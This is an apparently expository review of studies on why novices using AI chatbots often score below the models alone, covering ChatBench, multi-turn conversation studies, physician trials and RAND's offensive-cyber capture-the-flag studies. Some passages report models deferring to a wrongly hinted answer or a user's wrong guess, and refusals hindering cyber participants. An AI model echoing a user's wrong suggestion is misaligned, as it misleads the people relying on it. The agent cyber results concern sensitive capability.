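Accuracy is in percent. The figures with a model are for people who could use it right away. Others had to try each question themselves first, and their results with the model were similar.

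GPT-4o scored significantly higher than its users in every subject except moral reasoning. Llama did not significantly outscore its users in any subject, and its users beat it by 23 points on moral reasoning, where people did well by themselves. The two models' scores were about 25 points apart when they worked alone, but their users' scores were only 9 points apart.

Chang and colleagues think people lower accuracy by making a question more ambiguous when they put it in their own words, but raise it by catching some of the model's mistakes. The weaker model makes more mistakes for them to catch, which would explain why the shortfall appears mainly with the stronger model, as it did in the meta-analyses.

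To see where the errors came from, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts but that a user of the same model had got wrong. GPT-4o had more than 300 such conversations. In 36% of them, it gave the right answer and the user submitted a different one. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So in almost two thirds of these failures, the user never saw the answer the model would have given alone. For Llama, the share was 77%. A common cause was that the user asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information that a maths problem depended on.

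The ChatBench count is better evidence for lost information than anything in the Oxford trial, and the biology study has no such count. In the Oxford trial, about half of the wrong final answers followed a conversation in which the model had mentioned a relevant condition, compared with about a third in ChatBench. The second step is probably easier with multiple choice, because the user only has to match the model's conclusion to one of four options. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

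The ban on copying also makes the first loss larger. Chang and colleagues imposed it to imitate people who have a question in their heads and so have nothing to paste. The ban is reasonable for everyday questions, but a novice with a written task can often paste it. A participant who had pasted each high-school maths question into GPT-4o and submitted its answer would have scored about 85% instead of 70%.

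Rewording can also help. In some conversations, users correctly answered questions that GPT-4o alone got wrong more than nine times out of ten. GPT-4o had given the right answer in about half of those conversations, so the user's way of asking may have made the difference. The model's own score also depends on wording. When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to reply only with a letter, as many benchmarks do, it scored 49% on high-school maths, far below the people who were using it.

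### Tasks that arrive in pieces

A model can do badly even when the person eventually tells it everything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks with complete instructions, such as writing code or a database query, and split the instructions into small pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers did not warn the model under test that more information was coming. One task was a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time.

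All 15 models did worse this way, and their scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 97% to 73% on programming tasks and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original scores, so the new wording doesn't explain the drop. Splitting the instructions into just two messages was enough to lower the scores of the two models the researchers tested for this.

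Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the better runs with the worse ones. Scores near the top of the range fell by only 16%, but the gap between the top and the bottom more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same model could succeed in one run and fail in another when given the same facts.

The researchers attribute this partly to premature answers. A model that lacks a fact tends to guess it and propose a full solution, then keep too much of that solution after the user supplies the real fact. Repeating all the facts in one last message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%. GPT-4o scored 91% when it got the same facts in a single message with no earlier conversation, so the earlier exchange still lowered its score even after the facts were repeated.

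*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the model's interpretation of what the user wants, which becomes less accurate with each message. It tests a "mediator" that rewrites the user's messages before they reach the model, and this recovers much of the lost performance. The two explanations are compatible, since a wrong early guess can start this decline.

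The Oxford transcripts contain hints of the same problem. Seven people gave some of their symptoms late, and in two conversations the model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. This problem might also help explain why people who sent more messages did no better in the experiments that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed.

The loss for real users could be smaller or larger than 39%. Few people give facts strictly one at a time, so in that respect the test is harsher than real use. But the simulated user always supplied every fact by the end, while real people forget things and change their minds. Laban and colleagues expect the losses in real conversations to be larger. The Oxford trial and ChatBench can't confirm this, because neither measured how much of the loss came from the order in which people gave the facts.

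### Whether newer models lose less

Developers have since replaced the models in all of these experiments, and a better model might ask for missing facts or guess them correctly. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers responds that studies of newer versions in patient triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. But a model's own performance at triage doesn't show whether people can get the right advice from it.

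Everyday language doesn't seem to confuse current models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They got 70.1% of triage decisions right when the messages used natural wording and 63.6% when a rigid format required a single-letter answer. But the study tested how a message is worded, not what a lay person chooses to include in it.

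Models still do worse when a task is split across several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated their test with models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank only from 39% to 33%. Some of the models lost just 10 to 20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports a much larger improvement from training small open models to respond to a split-up task as they would to a complete one. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores. Training therefore seems able to fix the weakness, at least in small models and on tests of this kind, although Chen and colleagues say that even the most advanced models still have it.

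None of these studies involved lay people, and this sort of training can't recover a symptom the user never mentions. The model has to ask about it, or the user has to know to bring it up. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, would give a fairer picture of what users lose. It enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, participants name up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, before and after using either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. Because the causes are ranked, researchers can compare first choices with first choices, and the answers given beforehand show what each person already believed. The researchers also tested four models and 33 physicians on the same 48 cases.

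The biology study, which used models from mid-2025, partly tests this explanation. If novices fall short mainly because they leave things out, they should do nearly as well as the models when the whole question is already in writing. The biology questions were in writing, and most participants said they had asked the models directly for answers, yet participants still scored far below the best model on the molecular biology test. Omitted facts can hardly explain that gap unless participants rarely passed on the full question. They may have given the models the question in pieces, which Laban's results suggest would hurt performance, or they may have received the right answer and submitted another.

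## Second explanation: people give the model's answers the wrong weight

A novice who gives the model the whole question can still score below it if she reads its answer and submits a different one. In ChatBench, this happened in more than a third of the failures on questions that GPT-4o reliably got right alone. Some of these users probably trusted their own reasoning too much. Others may have been unable to tell a right reply from a wrong one. Advising users to follow the model more often would help the overconfident ones, but it would also lead those who can't judge its replies to accept its mistakes.

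### How trust and overlap affect accuracy

Kong and colleagues use their weighted sum of evidence to work out how much such errors should reduce performance. They treat evidence as a set of cues, small pieces of information such as a physical principle or a revealing detail in one of the answer options. The person and the AI each have some cues, and they may share some. Each cue raises or lowers a log-likelihood ratio and, on average, points towards the right answer.

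Capability measures how much evidence each has, and is written τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI. A human or AI with capability τ who answers alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 0 gives a 50% chance of being right, 0.5 gives 69%, 2 gives 84%, and 8 gives 98%.

Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If she and the AI both rely on the same textbook passage, she learns nothing new by hearing it from the AI. If she takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the passage twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Her awareness of the overlap, α, ranges from 0, when she treats all of the AI's evidence as new, to 1, when she allows for the overlap correctly.

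Trust, β, is the factor by which she multiplies the AI's evidence. When β is 1, she takes the evidence at face value. Below 1 she undertrusts the AI, and above 1 she overtrusts it. With a β of 0.285, she would treat an answer that the AI's evidence makes 95% likely as only 70% likely.

These quantities determine the two weights:

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

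Her accuracy is then Φ(r), where

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2λ w_H w_A τ_A))

The top of the fraction is how far her combined evidence pushes her towards the right answer on average. The bottom is how much this push varies between questions. The last term under the root grows with overlap, so counting shared evidence twice makes her answers more erratic without adding information.

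Suppose there is no overlap, the person's capability is 0.5, and the AI's is 2. If λ is zero, awareness has no effect, w_H equals 1, and w_A equals β.

| Who decides | w_H | w_A | r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 69% |
| AI alone | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Person with AI, trust 1 (rational) | 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 87% |
| Person with AI, trust 0.285 | 1 | 0.285 | 0.93 | 82% |

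For the rational person, the top of the fraction is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and the bottom is √(2 × 2.5) = 2.24, which gives 1.12. For the person with a trust of 0.285, the top is 0.5 + 0.285 × 2 = 1.07 and the bottom is √(2 × (0.5 + 0.285² × 2)) = √1.325 = 1.15, which gives 0.93.

The low-trust user gains 13 points from the AI but still scores about 2 points below it. She would tie with the AI at a trust of 0.375, where r is exactly 1, and beat it at any higher trust, even if she overtrusted it.

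### What a rational person would gain from the AI

A rational person never does worse than the AI, as the copying argument showed. An earlier version of the same theory, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), measures how much the AI's evidence can help her. It defines the value of a piece of evidence as how much it would reduce a person's expected losses if she used it as well as possible.

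A person's benefit from the AI is the value its evidence adds to her own, minus what she loses by using it badly. In the example, the AI could add about 18 points to her unaided score. She loses about 4 of them because she trusts it too little, which leaves the uplift of 13 (the figures are rounded).

Sometimes the best she can do is copy the AI's answer. If the overlap in the example were 25%, the AI would already have every cue that she has. The formula for a rational person would then give w_H = 0 and w_A = 1, and she would score 84% by copying. If she ignored the overlap and kept her trust at 0.285, she would score 78%.

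The theory assumes that the AI conveys the strength of its evidence along with its answer, so a rational person knows how likely each reply is to be right. People using a chatbot often have to guess this from a confidently worded paragraph, so some of what looks like undertrust may be a reasonable response to this uncertainty.

### When the person, the AI or the two together do best

Kong and colleagues also calculate who does best when the person ignores overlap completely (α = 0). The person does better alone than with the AI when

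τ_A < τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

and the AI does better alone than the two together when

τ_A > τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ).

Between these two limits, the person and the AI do best together. When there is no overlap and trust is below 0.5, the upper limit becomes τ_H/(1 − 2β). If trust is higher, there is no upper limit. In the example, trust is 0.285, so the limit is 0.5/0.43 = 1.16. Any AI that scores above about 78% on its own would therefore outscore this user.

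The next table shows how trust moves both limits. The capabilities are multiples of the person's own.

| Trust | A weak AI can do harm once overlap exceeds | At 90% overlap, the AI does harm below | At 50% overlap, the AI does best alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 1.72 |

Undertrust protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also means that a strong AI will outscore them sooner. The protection matters little to novices, because in this theory an AI can lower a person's accuracy only if it is less capable than she is. Even then the harm can be slight. A person with a capability of 1 scores 76% alone, and at 90% overlap and full trust she would lose at most about one percentage point. For a novice using a model that knows the field much better, only the upper limit matters, and more trust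 raises it.

If AI improves while people keep using it the same way, the AI eventually does better alone whenever there is any overlap. Amin and colleagues conclude that people would have to get better at using AI to delay that point.

### How much undertrust costs in practice

Kong and colleagues estimated trust from the part of ChatBench in which people answered each question alone, stated their confidence, then answered again with a model's help. They kept 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, all from conversations in which the model committed to one option. These people scored 61% alone and 82% with a model. GPT-4o scored 88.4% alone and its users 85.1%, a statistically significant difference. Llama-3.1-8b scored 78.7% alone and its users 79.5%, effectively a tie.

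The estimate of trust was 0.285 (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322), and a second method gave 0.254. People treated the two models similarly, even though one was far better than the other.

To see how much users would gain from judging better when to trust the model, the researchers simulated a rule for the questions on which the person and the model disagreed. The rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on that question. It sided with GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while real users did so in 70%. The rule would have raised users' accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%, closing most of the gap to GPT-4o. Copying GPT-4o every time would have done slightly better.

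The same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for Llama's users. Kong and colleagues think this is because the users could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, while the rule used only two numbers.

The 2.6 points are a simulated gain, and no real user could follow the rule exactly, because it relies on how often the model got each question right in up to 50 attempts. The estimate of trust has a related weakness, because it measures the model's evidence by the model's accuracy when researchers gave it the full question. If a user's poor wording led the model to a wrong answer, and the user followed that answer, the estimate can count this as too little trust in the model. The data also allow only a rough estimate of people's awareness of overlap, because the overlap was small (about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama), but they do rule out that people ignore it completely.

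GPT-4o's remaining shortfall of 3.3 points is much smaller than most in the full ChatBench data. Dropping the conversations without a clear recommendation probably removed much of the information loss. Undertrust therefore seems to explain most of a small gap, and poor conversations seem to explain much of the rest.

The theory suggests that undertrust this strong can't do much damage alone. With no overlap and trust of 0.285, the formula never puts a person more than about 2.5 points below the AI, whatever their capabilities. Someone who knows almost nothing has little evidence of her own to weigh against the AI's, so she follows the AI even if she discounts its evidence heavily.

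That is true only if she realises how little she knows. The answer depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so trust of 0.285 has the same effect as taking the AI at face value and counting her own evidence 3.5 times too heavily. To fall 17 points behind the AI in the example, a person with very little evidence would have to count it about 20 times too heavily, which would be extreme, though the novices in the biology study were certainly overconfident. The theory covers questions with two possible answers, so it can't give a precise figure for the 24-point shortfall on the molecular biology test, but it suggests that mild distrust would not be enough to produce it.

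### Physicians with a chatbot

The best-known case of people failing to benefit from a better model comes from medicine and involved experts. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to an hour to work through six difficult cases based on real patients. All had their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the physician was in.

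The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Information loss seems a less likely cause here than in the Oxford trial, because the physicians had each case in writing and knew which findings mattered. The scores don't show whether GPT-4 gave physicians the better answer in their conversations, so they can't establish that physicians don't listen to AI, as many people have concluded. Goh and colleagues instead suggest prompting as an explanation. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while 29 of the 50 physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it rewarded complete lists of findings, which a model can write faster than a physician with about nine minutes per case.

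The trial took place in late 2023, and later trials have mostly been more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on what to do for a patient rather than on what the patient had. Physicians with GPT-4 scored at least six points higher than those without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 34 students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without one did. The students with a model were willing to accept a diagnosis that they would not have reached alone.

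The gains are not universal. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which reports a radiology experiment, found that physicians got no clear benefit from GPT-4's standard output and that the way the model explained its answers affected how much they gained. GPT-4 often erred on those cases, so the physicians had good reason to be somewhat cautious. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that benefits may be larger when physicians are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

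### When the model is wrong

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, shows undertrust and overtrust in the same people most clearly. The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The researchers gave CORA each question in full, so a badly worded message could not have caused any of the loss.

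Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. From the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, one can work out what happened to all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians' final answers were about 5 percentage points less accurate. They did not follow CORA's correct advice 61 times, and six times they abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with. They gained 31 right answers by keeping their own when CORA was wrong. If they had always copied CORA, they would have lost those 31 right answers but gained 67 others.

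The physicians also showed overtrust 17 times, when they abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one or for another wrong one. Undertrust explains why they scored below CORA. Overtrust doesn't contribute to that gap, because CORA was wrong on the same questions. Someone who always knew whether the physician or CORA was right would have scored 94%, well above either, and the two errors together explain why the physicians fell so far below that score.

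The citations made people more willing to follow CORA whether or not it was right. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they accepted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where they did. Physicians did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease and drug but did not show that the answer was correct.

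These last figures are based on few decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so physicians may have found support more easily for answers that already seemed plausible to them. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may also come from having a second look. Still, the direction of the result fits a trial included in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. According to the review, however, most of the evidence for this kind of harm comes from single studies or weak designs.

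Less training seems to make overtrust worse. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, the more senior residents were much less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The odds ratio was 0.09, but with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller. Novices have less training than any of these residents, so they are presumably even easier to mislead.

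### What novices can tell from a reply

To give each answer the right weight, a novice needs some sign of whether it is correct. The Oxford trial suggested that lay people have few such signs, since the conditions they chose from a model's suggestions were right only slightly more often than the suggestions as a whole. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with physicians more directly. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful for taking action the answers were.

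The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on most measures. The lay people gave all three models about equally good ratings. They found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the physicians judged those replies more accurate and complete.

This is weak evidence that lay people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The two groups rated different qualities, there were very few raters, and the study compared models that were all fairly good. A lay reader might still notice an answer that was badly wrong. But readers who rate better and worse replies alike probably can't give the better ones more weight, and ChatBench users treated a strong and a weak model in much the same way.

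### Following the AI in front of other people

A person may also reject advice that she believes, because she doesn't want others to see her relying on it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers in the United States to sort images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change the answer. An evaluator would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

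Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when the evaluator could not see the switch and 26.2% of the time when the evaluator could. With the evaluator watching, their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

The effect appeared even though Almog told the workers that evaluators would judge them on their likely accuracy at the same task with the same AI. It also persisted when Almog assured evaluators that all the workers had strong records and let the workers know this. The workers seemed mostly afraid of looking unsure of their own judgement. Their fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong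 answer.

These workers were experienced and had their income at stake, and the AI gave them recommendations rather than conversing with them. Novices in an experiment may feel some of the same pressure if they know researchers are reading their messages. A novice working in private would not feel it, so she might follow the model more readily than a study suggests. Judging by Almog's result, the difference in accuracy would be a few points.

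### When deferring more is good advice

A person should overrule the model only if she is right more often than it is when they disagree. The dermatologists did not meet this standard. In 92 decisions where exactly one of the two was right, the physician either kept her own right answer (31 decisions) or did not adopt CORA's (61). Following CORA would have been better even when a physician saw no support in the citations. In the 75 such cases where only one of them was right at first, CORA was right in 50, and the physicians ended up right in 40.

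Most novices have even less reason to overrule a strong model. Following a wrong answer lowers a novice's score only on questions she would otherwise have got right. In the biology study, people without models got about 5% of the virology questions and about 10% of the human pathogen questions right. Even if the model had got all of those questions wrong, deferring to it would have lowered their scores by no more than about 5 or 10 percentage points. It could have raised their scores by far more, which fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that novices who deferred more tended to do better.

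But a novice who defers completely only reproduces the model's answers and gives up the chance to catch its mistakes. If many people copy the same model, they all make the same mistakes. A test score also counts every error equally, whereas a physician might reasonably accept a slightly lower average to avoid a few dangerous treatments, if she can recognise them.

A user who defers to the model can still score below it if she has already influenced its answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave the same three models 100 medical exam questions with a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. A user's tentative guess is less forceful than that hint, so the effect in ordinary conversation is probably smaller. Still, the model may agree with a novice's wrong guess only because she suggested it, and deferring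 to the model would then not correct her mistake.

A novice also has to know which model to follow. The biology novices could consult several models, and about half of the novices expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. Deferring more wouldn't help them choose between those answers, but a record of how each model had done on similar questions would.

Advising a novice to defer more to the model therefore makes sense when she can give it the complete question without hinting at an answer, has good reason to think it outperforms her on such questions, and can't reliably spot its mistakes. The advice is much less useful for a long project, where she has to decide what to ask next before there is any answer to accept.

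## Third explanation: the person should not be directing each step

On a long task, a novice can describe everything accurately, believe every reply and still fail, because she also has to decide what to ask for. Suppose a volunteer at a public library wants to know whether opening in the evenings has brought in more visitors. She has a year of daily counts from a door sensor, split between two spreadsheets with different date formats. The sensor recorded 9999 on days when it broke down.

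She asks a chatbot how to join two spreadsheets, average a column and draw a chart, and it answers each question correctly. But nobody has checked the data for impossible values, and three days of faulty readings out of 300 would raise the average from 200 visitors to 298. If the sensor broke down after evening opening began, she will wrongly report that evening opening increased visitor numbers.

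She didn't know that analysts look at the highest and lowest values in a column before averaging it. The previous two explanations don't fit this failure well, because she couldn't have told the model about faulty values she hadn't noticed, and she had no wrong advice to reject. An agent with both files and the original question would choose the steps itself and could check for faulty values without being asked.

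Small differences in skill add up over a chain of decisions. If a task takes ten decisions and a single mistake spoils the result, a person who gets each decision right 90% of the time will succeed 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while someone who is right 98% of the time will succeed 82% of the time. If the first person caught and repaired half of her mistakes, her chance would rise to about 60% (0.95¹⁰), but a novice often can't tell that a step has failed.

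The argument that a novice could simply copy the model also fails on long tasks if the model is a chatbot that can't open her files. The chatbot gives her instructions, and her result depends on how she carries them out. An agent returns finished work, which she can copy.

This explanation should therefore matter little for ChatBench or the short biology questions, which ask for a single answer, and much more for projects that take hours. The biology study included one such project, the 13-hour virology problem, but its result is hard to interpret because of refusals by two of the models. There is better evidence from computer security.

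### RAND's two studies

Researchers often test hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. Participants find weaknesses in a system built for the purpose and recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they succeeded.

RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran a randomized trial of this kind for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, from novices to technically trained participants, attempted three chains of challenges. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

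Access to the models mostly made no significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these speedups were not significant either.

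Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because the models seemed to give people some basic skills and enough motivation to keep going. We would expect this pattern if novices could get started with a model's help but couldn't direct a long sequence of steps. But the later questions may also have been too hard for the models, no matter how well anyone directed them. Refusals were also an obstacle. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

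RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour each. The human participants had had eight hours. The agents' computing cost under $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

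The results without a human also came from newer models, so they don't show that people had been holding the models back. Separating the two effects would require results for older and newer models, each with and without a human, and RAND reports only two of those four combinations.

| | A person directs the model by chat | The model works as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No result |
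| Models of early 2026 | No result | Agents solved every challenge |

The design therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the person. Running Opus 4.1 as an agent on the same challenges or giving a new group of novices Opus 4.6 in a chat window would help. Even then, the agent would have another advantage, because it can run commands and read the results.

There are two smaller reasons for caution. First, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target system, so at least one run did not start from scratch. Second, RAND's researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, since a CTF comes with a written goal and the agents needed so little help, but in the second study the researchers operated the agents themselves and no novices took part.

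A harmless experiment at Anthropic suggests that the change of model may have mattered a lot. In August 2025, two teams of employees who were not robotics experts tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the researchers first checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. The team with Claude finished four of the tasks in 181 minutes, while the team without it took 361.

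In 2026 the researchers gave those four tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, working as an agent. It finished them in under 10 minutes on average. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on. The human team had struggled to choose how to connect to the robot's sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly found the best way. Across the tasks, it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

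So removing the people in 2025 would have made the result worse, but by 2026 the model no longer needed their direction. The same could be true of RAND's challenges. But Anthropic was testing its own product, with only one team in each condition, so the exact speeds mean little.

### The same models by chat and as agents

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a university competition that comes closer to separating the person's contribution from the model's. The researchers wrote 17 new challenges with a security firm's help and gave human teams 24 hours to solve them. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF before.

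During the competition, the researchers also ran the same three models as agents on the same challenges. They tried each model with four ready-made agent frameworks. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time.

| Challenges solved, out of 17 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
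| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best agent would have come second among the human teams, after about four hours of running time and $95 in model costs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have come third. People had access to the same models, so these agents' lead over most of the human teams can't be due to newer models.

In the table, Opus 4.1, one of the models that RAND's participants used by chat, solved 10 of 17 challenges as an agent. RAND's challenges may have been harder, but a 2025 model could do more by itself than a novice's results with it would suggest. But the choice of framework mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges with one framework and 3 with another. The two weaker frameworks restricted the model to special tools or a fixed set of tools, while the better ones let it install what it needed and type commands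 directly.

Advising people to let the model do the work is therefore incomplete, because they still have to pick a good agent. The second-place result somewhat overstates how well agents perform, since it is the best of twelve combinations and the researchers learned which was best only by running them all. They also did not randomly assign people to work by chat or with an agent.

### Why handing over the task by chat was not enough

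The chat logs cast some doubt on the idea that novices fail because they break up tasks badly. Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". Many participants had given the AI the whole task, yet most human teams still scored below the best agents.

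At each step, the assistant suggested a command, and the user ran it and pasted back the output, typically within 23 seconds. Users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges read a sample of the conversations and thought users were passing commands and output between the model and the computer without judging the steps for themselves.

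The model was already directing much of the work in these conversations, so poor direction by novices can't be the whole explanation. Some of the loss probably came from missing information. The challenge author noticed that strong users gave the model error messages, relevant outputs and their own guesses about what was happening, while a lower-scoring team supplied much less. An agent receives the output of each command it runs, so nobody has to choose what to copy.

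Refusals may have contributed too. Ninety-one percent of the errors caused by the models' safety restrictions occurred in conversations with people who had little experience using AI for security work. Tang and colleagues report that the agents did not run into these problems.

Novices did struggle to direct the work when the model's plan failed. On hard challenges, people with little security knowledge kept working on an approach that could not succeed. Some of the weakest teams then repeatedly pasted the same challenge into the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, while novice AI users overall succeeded 27% of the time. People presumably did this more on challenges they had already failed, so the comparison exaggerates how bad the tactic was.

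Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Among participants who knew little about security, 91% of those who had used AI for it a good deal solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those who had little experience using AI for it. The groups were small and participants rated their own knowledge, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

One participant finished second among those with no experience in any of the subjects by repeatedly asking the assistant to explain things, then using what they learned to give it new tasks. The participant said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing which questions to ask.

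An agent can supply some of that missing structure. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a computer science student, new to hacking, who used an agent framework on practice challenges. She found that it gave her an overview of the work and an order to do it in. She was one of the paper's two authors, so her account is useful mainly as an illustration.

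### Teams that chose their own way of working

Another competition, held in 2025, let teams decide how much to leave to the model. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses its main track, in which teams of up to three people had ten days to solve 16 challenges. Some steered a model by hand, some built agents that ran without intervention, and some combined the two.

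| How the team worked | Teams | Average solved | Range | Reverse engineering | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 | 12% | 29% |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 | 0% | 50% |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 | 44% | 33% |

The last two columns give the average share of teams that solved each challenge of that type. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and the web challenges involved flaws in websites.

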